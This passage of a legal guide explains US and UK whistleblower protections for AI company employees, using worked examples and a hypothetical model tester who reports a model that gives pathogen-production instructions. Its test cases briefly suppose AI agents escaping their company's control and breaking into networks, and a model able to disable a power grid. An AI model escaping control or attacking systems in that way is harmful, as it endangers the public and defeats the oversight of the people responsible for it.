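Neither statute protects a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or concerns something the employee discovered while providing services to such an agency. For example, an engineer who finds that a model can disable a power grid while adapting it for the National Security Agency would not be protected for reporting this. If a colleague found the same capability during the company's ordinary tests, the colleague's report would probably be protected, as long as it didn't concern the agency's activities.

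A separate law, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who report dangers to certain officials, including inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. But it leaves enforcement to the president and does not let the employee sue. None of these laws permits giving classified information to someone who is not authorized to receive it.

### The False Claims Act

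Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors had sold the Union army worthless goods. The act covers companies that knowingly submit a false claim for federal money or use a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The act applies only when a company has broken the law, but it can make neglecting a safety test very expensive.

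Under the False Claims Act, an invoice can be false even if every figure on it is correct. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed the government for therapy by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if it makes specific claims about a service while hiding that it broke a material requirement. The Court called the materiality standard "demanding" because the act does not punish every breach of contract. If officials knew about a breach and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A company's published safety policy therefore matters little under the act unless the contract includes it or the government relied on it when paying.

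A private person can sue on the government's behalf. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The person who filed receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department takes over the suit, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that these private suits violate the Constitution, but several appeals courts had upheld them, including the one that covers California.

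The government has used the act against companies with poor computer security. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by Brian Markus, its former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million. In 2025, Illumina paid $9.8 million over security flaws in its gene-sequencing machines. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. That position helps employees who report weak security before a theft.

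The act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop a violation. They can go directly to court and recover double back pay. But according to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, they must show that they would have kept their jobs if they had not reported. Under § 4712, a whistleblower need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

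Marseilles Jefferson's case against Science Applications International Corporation shows why it is worth using both laws. Jefferson ran security scans on an Air Force training network and objected when an official wanted to leave some computers out. The company later dismissed him. According to Law.co's *Jefferson v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2026), a judge rejected his False Claims Act claim in August 2026 because he had not identified any money or property that the company wrongly kept from the government. His claim under § 4701 will go to trial.

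### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI company sells a federal agency two years of access to a model for $40 million, billed in eight invoices of $5 million. The contract requires the company to test whether each new version can help with biological weapons, and to have outside experts try once a year to steal the model's weights. With each invoice, a manager certifies that the company has met these requirements. An engineer knows that the company dropped the biological weapons tests before the first invoice and never hired the experts.

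A court would first estimate the government's loss. If the service was worth $10 million less than the agency paid, the act triples that to $30 million. It also adds a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim, or $112,000 to $232,000 for eight invoices. The company would owe about $30.1 million to $30.2 million. If the Justice Department joined the case, the engineer would receive between $4.5 million and $7.6 million. If it did not, the engineer would receive between $7.5 million and $9.1 million.

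The company would argue that the agency got a working model and lost nothing. An email in which an official refused to pay without the test certificate would be good evidence against that. If officials learned about the missing tests and kept paying, the engineer's case would be much weaker.

The amounts would be tiny under one of the $1 agreements, because tripling a $1 loss gives $3 and a single false claim would add only one penalty. The False Claims Act may therefore give employees the least incentive to report when the government gets a model almost for free.

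### Section 43B in Britain

Section 43B protects a worker who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show that someone's health or safety has been, is being or "is likely to be endangered". The employer need not have broken any law, and the danger can be outside Britain. The section also covers disclosures about crimes and breaches of legal obligations, including likely future ones and those under foreign law.

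The word "likely" could cause difficulty because an appeal tribunal interpreted it as "more probable than not" in *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a breach of a legal obligation. If the same meaning applies to safety, the worker must believe that people will probably be endangered, but need not believe that they will probably be hurt. A bus company endangers its passengers by sending out a bus with faulty brakes, even if the bus gets back safely. By the same reasoning, releasing a model that gives effective help with biological weapons arguably endangers people immediately.

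The disclosure must contain facts. In an example British judges have used, a hospital worker discloses information by complaining that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks, but not by saying only that the hospital is breaking safety rules. An employee of an AI company would similarly need to describe the test results, not just call the model unsafe.

Reporting to the employer is the simplest route. A worker can also speak to a lawyer for legal advice, or report to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its area and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. The list does not appear to include the UK AI Security Institute. It does include the Health and Safety Executive, whose area covers dangers to the public from work activities. This could include the release of an AI model, although the agency mostly deals with workplaces such as factories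 and building sites. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters within a listed regulator's area.

A disclosure under section 43B can be protected even if the worker makes it to the press, which the American laws in this report do not offer. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have raised the matter before, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, but this last condition does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A serious risk of mass deaths could well qualify, though a tribunal would ask why the worker did not go to a regulator. Publishing instructions for making a weapon would be hard to defend as reasonable.

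British law defines workers to include employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally, but generally not people who run their own business with the AI company as a client. An evaluator employed by an outside testing organization has protection against that organization, but usually not against the AI company. The law normally does not cover people who work entirely in California for a British company.

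A dismissed employee can ask an employment tribunal for compensation, which has no upper limit in whistleblowing cases. The report must have been the main reason for the dismissal, which is a harder test to meet than the American "contributing factor" standard. An employee who applies within seven days of the dismissal may get an order that continues their pay until the hearing. A contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure, but a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Acts.

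### The four test cases

The table's entries for the American laws apply to an employee whose company has an ordinary federal contract and who reports a risk to one of the listed recipients. The entry for section 43B applies to an employee who works in London and reports a risk to the employer.

| Case | §§ 4712 and 4701 | False Claims Act | Section 43B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent release | Good chance, if the danger need not involve the contract | No, unless the company misled the government to get paid | Yes, with specific test results |
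| False assurance | Good chance, for the same danger | Yes, if the assurance was material to a federal payment | Yes |
| Weak security | Yes, if it breaches a security rule in the contract | Yes, if the company falsely certified its security | Probably, if it breaches a legal duty |
| Escaped agents | Depends on what the agents threaten | Only if the company made false claims about its controls | Depends on the threat, or on a likely crime |

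These laws make the biggest difference in the silent release. Securities, export-control and privacy law barely help the employee there, and Section 1102.5 requires a plausible breach of some law. Under § 4712, reporting the danger is enough. Unlike SB 53, § 4712 does not limit protection to certain safety staff or set a minimum number of deaths. A federal contract can also strengthen a claim under Section 1102.5, because punishing an employee for reporting the danger would violate a federal statute, and a colleague could report that violation.

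An employee reporting the false assurance already has good options under securities and consumer-protection law. The False Claims Act adds a possible share of the recovery and doesn't require proof that any investor or consumer was misled. The danger clause is less helpful in the weak security case, because someone must steal the weights and then misuse them before anyone is hurt. A contract that requires particular security controls gives the employee a much firmer basis for a report.

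Both § 4712 and section 43B cover dangers that have not yet caused harm, so an employee who warns about agents before they escape does not have to settle whether Section 1102.5 covers future violations. But the danger must be to health or safety. A warning that agents might shut down a hospital's network clearly qualifies, while a warning only that they might expose data, as the attack on Hugging Face mainly did, might not. In London, the employee could instead report a likely computer crime, though the company might again reply that nobody intended the break-in.

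## Preparing and filing a report

Ines is a hypothetical employee who tests models for biological risks at a private San Francisco AI company that has no federal contracts. She is a Portuguese citizen on an H-1B visa, so her right to stay in the United States depends on her job. In December 2026, in 31 of 40 trials, a new model gives her workable instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. On Tuesday, January 12, 2027, the company releases the model and announces that testing "found no serious risk".

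This is the false assurance case, and the dates below are based on the law as it was in early December 2026. SB 53 probably covers someone with Ines's job, but she would rather not depend on meeting its threshold for deaths and damage.

### Separating facts from fears

On January 14, Ines reads the announcement and drafts an email saying that the company is reckless and that people could die. That may be true, but the email doesn't identify a breach of any law, so a court could treat it like the teacher's complaint in *Carter*. A report is probably too general if an outsider reading it would not know which document to ask for.

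She starts again with what she has seen herself. She ran the 40 trials, sent the results to the head of safety on December 18, and has read the announcement. She doesn't know whether anyone will misuse the model or whether the chief executive saw the results. She still includes her fears, because they help a busy official see why the matter is urgent, but she puts them in one sentence at the end and marks it as her own judgment.

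If she doubted her reading of the results, she could get a second opinion without revealing confidential information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026).

### Finding a statement that a law covers

Over the weekend, Ines compares the announcement with her results. She also finds the same sentence on a slide the company showed investors during a recent sale of shares. Securities law applies to the slide, and consumer-protection law applies to the public announcement.

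Naming these laws in her report would document her belief, but if she cites only one, the company may later argue that she had no other breach in mind. She writes instead that the sentence "may have misled customers and investors, which I believe is illegal". This wording covers both laws and avoids a section number she might get wrong.

### Taking legal advice

Ines speaks to a lawyer on January 19. Advice can cost money and takes several days, during which the model stays available to the public. But it can prevent mistakes that can't be undone, such as telling a manager first and losing her job before she reports to the SEC. She could find a lawyer through AIWI, which refers insiders to specialists who often work for free.

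An employee preparing a report cannot count on the company's in-house lawyers to keep her secrets from the company, because they represent it. Using her work laptop is also risky. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her own lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work computer that her employer had said it might monitor.

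At their first meeting, the lawyer asks the employee for her employment contract and visa papers. The contract has an arbitration clause, and under the terms of her visa she might have to leave the country if she loses her job. She needs to plan for both, but neither makes it unwise to report.

### Reporting inside or outside the company

If the employee reported internally first, the company could correct the announcement within a day, and Section 1102.5 would protect her from retaliation. Reporting internally would also be fairer to colleagues who may have made an honest mistake. But Dodd-Frank would not protect her if the company fired her before she had written to the SEC. An employee who has spent weeks messaging managers without submitting anything in writing to the SEC does not yet have Dodd-Frank's protection.

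Going to the SEC first avoids that problem, but retaliation is hard to prove if the tip stays secret. She could solve that by telling her manager about the tip, but she would then lose her anonymity.

When deciding awards, the SEC treats information as received on the date an employee reported it internally, as long as the employee also reports it to the SEC within 120 days. This rule doesn't backdate protection from retaliation.

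Ines decides to do both. Her lawyer files a written tip with the SEC on Monday, January 25, and she reports internally two days later.

### Choosing the agency

The SEC is the natural choice because of the investor slide, and it is the only one of the likely agencies that could pay her an award. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over similar statements and can act on the public announcement even if no investor relied on it. The FTC can also act on the announcement, but reporting to it would give her no additional protection.

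Sending the facts to several agencies raises the chance that one will act. But more people will then know about the report, and any differences between the versions could hurt the employee's credibility. Her lawyer sends the same two pages to the SEC and the attorney general, and leaves the FTC for later.

The table shows who may receive a report under each law and the time limit for filing a retaliation claim. The time limit runs from the date of the retaliation unless otherwise noted.

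| Protecting law | Who may receive the report | Deadline for a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, Section 1102.5 | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the breach | One year for a complaint to the Labor Commissioner or a suit for the civil penalty; probably three years to sue for damages |
| California public-policy claim | No fixed list | Two years to sue |
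| Dodd-Frank | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | Three years from when the employee knew or should have known the facts, on the safest reading |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A federal regulator or law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, counted from the retaliation or from learning of it |
| Federal contractor laws, §§ 4712 and 4701 | Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, federal contract staff, law enforcement, a court or grand jury, or a company employee responsible for addressing misconduct | Three years to complain to the inspector general; two more years to sue once that process is exhausted |
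| False Claims Act | No fixed list, since the act protects efforts to stop a violation | Three years to sue |
| Sanctions and money-laundering program, 31 U.S.C. § 5323 | The Treasury, the Justice Department, another federal regulator or law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | 90 days to complain to the Labor Department |
| Section 43B (Britain) | The employer, a legal adviser or a listed regulator; others, including the press, on strict conditions | Three months, or six where an extension that Parliament passed in 2025 applies; seven days to ask for continued pay |

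The U.S. Code's *Title 15, § 78u–6* limits the time for filing a Dodd-Frank retaliation suit to six years from the retaliation or three years from when the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. An employee who knows why she lost her job can avoid the argument over how these limits fit together by suing within three years of the retaliation.

### Keeping a record

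On January 27, Ines talks to her manager, who is friendly and promises to look into it. A conversation keeps the mood good and may get the sentence corrected sooner, but nobody could later prove what she said. That afternoon she emails a short summary of the conversation to the manager and the head of compliance, and both reply.

Her case could depend on those replies, as the Ninth Circuit's *Lokker v. Walmart Inc* (2025) shows. Ryan Lokker complained to Walmart's corporate office about how his store handled cold goods. He lost his claim for punitive damages because he had no evidence that the store manager knew of the complaint before Lokker's dismissal. On appeal, he pointed to internal logs suggesting that Walmart had referred his complaints to the manager. The judges would not consider the logs because he had not presented them to the trial court in time.

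Ines also keeps a handwritten diary at home with dates, names and what people said. It contains no test results, so she can show it to a lawyer or a judge without a dispute over trade secrets.

### Taking documents

An employee will probably lose access to company files within minutes of being dismissed, and the company might delete the evidence, so she has good reason to copy it now. But copying can breach her contract, and both federal securities laws protect only a "lawful act". A bulk download is also easy for a company to find in its logs, and its lawyers often look for one first.

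Mary Cafasso copied nearly 11 gigabytes of her employer's files while preparing a fraud suit under the False Claims Act. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit saw some merit in letting whistleblowers take documents despite a confidentiality agreement, but said that they would have to show why they reasonably needed those documents. Cafasso could not, because she had taken far too much. The company won its claim for breach of contract and $300,000 in legal fees.

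Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied files that he considered evidence of wrongdoing, and the bank sued him for it. In 2017, a federal judge let him argue that the public interest in whistleblowing excused the copying, because a jury could find that the files were reasonably connected to his reports. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022.

Copying confidential documents can reduce what an employee recovers in court, even if the company discovers it only after dismissing them. Christine McKennon copied confidential papers because she feared that her employer would fire her over her age. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court let her discrimination claim continue. But it held that if the company would have fired her for the copying alone, she should generally not get her job back, and her back pay should stop on the day the company found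 out.

Ines gives her lawyer only the two-page summary of results that she wrote. The trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosure to a lawyer for this purpose. She lists only the file names, dates and authors of everything else, including the transcripts.

### Going to the press

A reporter contacts Ines on January 29. Publicity can work much faster than an agency, as OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements showed, and it may be the only warning the company's customers get. But no American law in the table lists journalists as recipients, and a company can often trace a leak when only a few people had seen the results.

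In *Tides v. Boeing*, two auditors who had leaked information to a newspaper argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected them. The law covers employees who "cause information to be provided" to the government, and they argued that a newspaper story could do that by prompting an investigation. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because it would have protected almost any leak. The auditors had also complained to supervisors, but Boeing could point to the leak as its reason for firing them.

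The same could happen to Ines if she gave an interview now. Her earlier reports would stay protected, but the company would have a separate and probably lawful reason to dismiss her, so she declines to comment. If she had spoken to the reporter before reporting to anyone else, she would have had almost no protection, so a plan to tell a journalist before telling any official is a warning sign.

Ganz and Koch take different positions in the two versions of their guide on whether the law should protect public disclosure. In the PDF, they call such protection unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend it. In the web version, they write that an excellent bill would include it, at least for imminent danger to public health and safety. "Unprecedented" is too strong, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that federal law protected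 an air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to flight security. That statute covers civil servants, so it would not help Ines, but legislators could use it as a model.

### Thirty known whistleblowers

Ines also wants to know what usually happens to people in her position. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, mostly using interviews and news reports. They left a field blank when they had too little evidence, so many of their results are ranges.

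At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money was a motive in 27 percent of cases. Only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them, so that figure is weak evidence of how much awards would matter if more people could get them. Half made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it.

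Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unfairly. The effect on careers was negative in about half the cases and positive in at least 17 percent.

Only four of the 30 notable whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those four were later exposed. Beri and Baker suspect that distress led some people to overlook anonymity. Their more convincing explanation is that people who stay anonymous rarely become famous enough to be listed, so Ines can't infer from this list that anonymity is unusual or that it fails half the time.

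The sample has other limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people whose reports had some effect, so it cannot show how they differ from people who were ignored or never reported. It also has only 30 cases. Even if they had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, a retaliation rate of 57 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence agencies, where the legal risks are very different from those at an AI company. The study gives Ines good reason to prepare for retaliation, but she cannot use it to estimate how likely retaliation is.

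### The dismissal and the deadlines

On Friday, March 5, 2027, the company tells Ines that a reorganization has eliminated her job. This is 37 days after her email, so the 90-day presumption in California's Section 98.6 applies. Human resources offers her four months' pay if she gives up all legal claims.

Signing the agreement would give her money immediately and spare her a lawsuit that could take years. But it would probably end her state claims, which may be worth much more. California law gives departing employees at least five business days to consider such an agreement, and she uses that time to consult her lawyer. She also asks in writing for her personnel file, which the company must generally provide within 30 days. If the file is full of praise until January, it would undermine any later claim by the company that she performed badly.

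She next has to choose between filing a complaint with the California Labor Commissioner and suing. Under *Section 98.7* of the California Labor Code (2024), she can sue without going to the commissioner first. She doesn't need a lawyer to file a complaint, and the commissioner can order the company to rehire her and pay lost wages. Filing a complaint also pauses the deadline for suing under state law until the commissioner decides, which should take no more than a year. The office's investigators are neutral and do not represent her. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* warns that other people can request most of the information the investigators gather, so she should keep sensitive test details out of the complaint.

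She has until March 5, 2028, to file it. The deadline for a lawsuit under Section 1102.5 is less certain because the section doesn't set one. A general California rule, published by FindLaw, gives people three years to sue over a liability created by statute, other than a penalty. The California Supreme Court explained in *Pineda v. Bank of America* that suits for penalties normally have a one-year limit. Section 1102.5 offers both damages and a penalty, and the trial judge in *Lokker* applied the one-year limit to the whole claim. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling as to damages, but it didn't say which limit applies instead, and its decision is not binding precedent. Ines probably has until March 2030 to sue for damages, but suing within a year would avoid the dispute and keep the penalty of up to $10,000 available.

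If the company had been listed, her most important deadline would have been the one under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees have 180 days to file (18 U.S.C. § 1514A), so hers would have ended on September 1, 2027. People often miss this deadline because they spend that time negotiating with human resources, which usually doesn't extend it. Federal courts also tend to count from the day the company announces the dismissal, even if the employee stays on the payroll for another two months.

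### Arbitration

When she joined the company, Ines agreed to take any dispute with it to a private arbitrator. She would have no jury and almost no right to appeal, and the public might never learn what the company did. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and California courts make the employer pay most of its costs, but a company that wants to keep test results out of the news has more to gain from it than an employee does.

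Many employees discover an arbitration clause only after they are dismissed. It is usually in the papers they signed when they were hired, and some companies let new employees opt out within the first month. California passed a law to stop employers from requiring these agreements, but the Ninth Circuit blocked it in 2023. Ines will therefore probably have to arbitrate her Section 1102.5 claim, and perhaps her Dodd-Frank claim too.

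Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt from forced arbitration, but other claims may not be, so an employee of a listed company might have to argue the same dismissal before both a judge and an arbitrator. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, no agreement can waive the "rights and remedies" that the section gives employees of federal contractors. The Fifth Circuit held in *Robertson v. Intratek* (2020) that this does not ban forced arbitration.

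The arbitration clause doesn't bind the government. A California appeals court held in 2023 that Uber could not use its drivers' arbitration agreements to stop the Labor Commissioner from suing it. This gives Ines a strong reason to file a complaint with the commissioner, who can bring a public case if the company refuses to comply with a decision in Ines's favor.

### Visas

Federal rules generally let H-1B workers stay for up to 60 days after their employment ends, or until their authorized stay expires if that is sooner. For Ines, the 60 days end on May 4, 2027, long before any of her legal deadlines. These rules are slightly better for workers than Ganz and Koch suggest when they write that foreign employees who lose their jobs for whistleblowing will have their visas revoked.

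Within that time, another employer can file a petition for her, and she can generally start work there as soon as the petition is filed. She could also apply to change to another status, or return to Portugal and continue the case from there. A lawsuit does not by itself extend her stay. Colleagues on an L-1 visa, which is for transfers within a company, are in a worse position because they cannot use it to work for a new employer.

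A court order could help Ines more than damages. A California judge can grant temporary relief if an employee or the Labor Commissioner asks for it and shows reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. If a judge put Ines back on the payroll by early May, she might keep her immigration status. Her lawyer would have to act within days, which is one reason to discuss the visa before making a report.

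An employer may also threaten an employee's visa status, for example by hinting that it will not support a renewal if the employee keeps complaining. The Labor Commissioner treats immigration-related threats as a form of retaliation, so Ines would record the date and exact words of any threat. A routine notice to the immigration authorities is not necessarily retaliation, because employers must send one when an H-1B job ends.

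### Gaps for safety researchers

Ganz and Koch point out that in some states, an employer can argue that a report by a safety researcher or a red-teamer (someone who attacks models to find their weaknesses) was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. Section 1102.5, whose current text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), rules out that argument, so Ines has more protection than many people who do the same work elsewhere. An evaluator in a state without such a rule could lose on this point.

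Most laws protect only employees, which leaves out people who test models as volunteers. The guide also recommends covering outside evaluators and their staff, along with board members and job applicants. This would fill a gap, because a volunteer who finds the same 31 dangerous answers as Ines has no job to lose but can still lose access to the model.

Ganz and Koch are also concerned about pay. They cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An award of lost salary alone would therefore leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. They think courts would probably let employees recover lost equity under existing law, but they want statutes to provide for this explicitly. Until then, an employee in Ines's position should keep her own copies of her share grants and vesting schedule, which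 she can do without taking anything confidential about the model.
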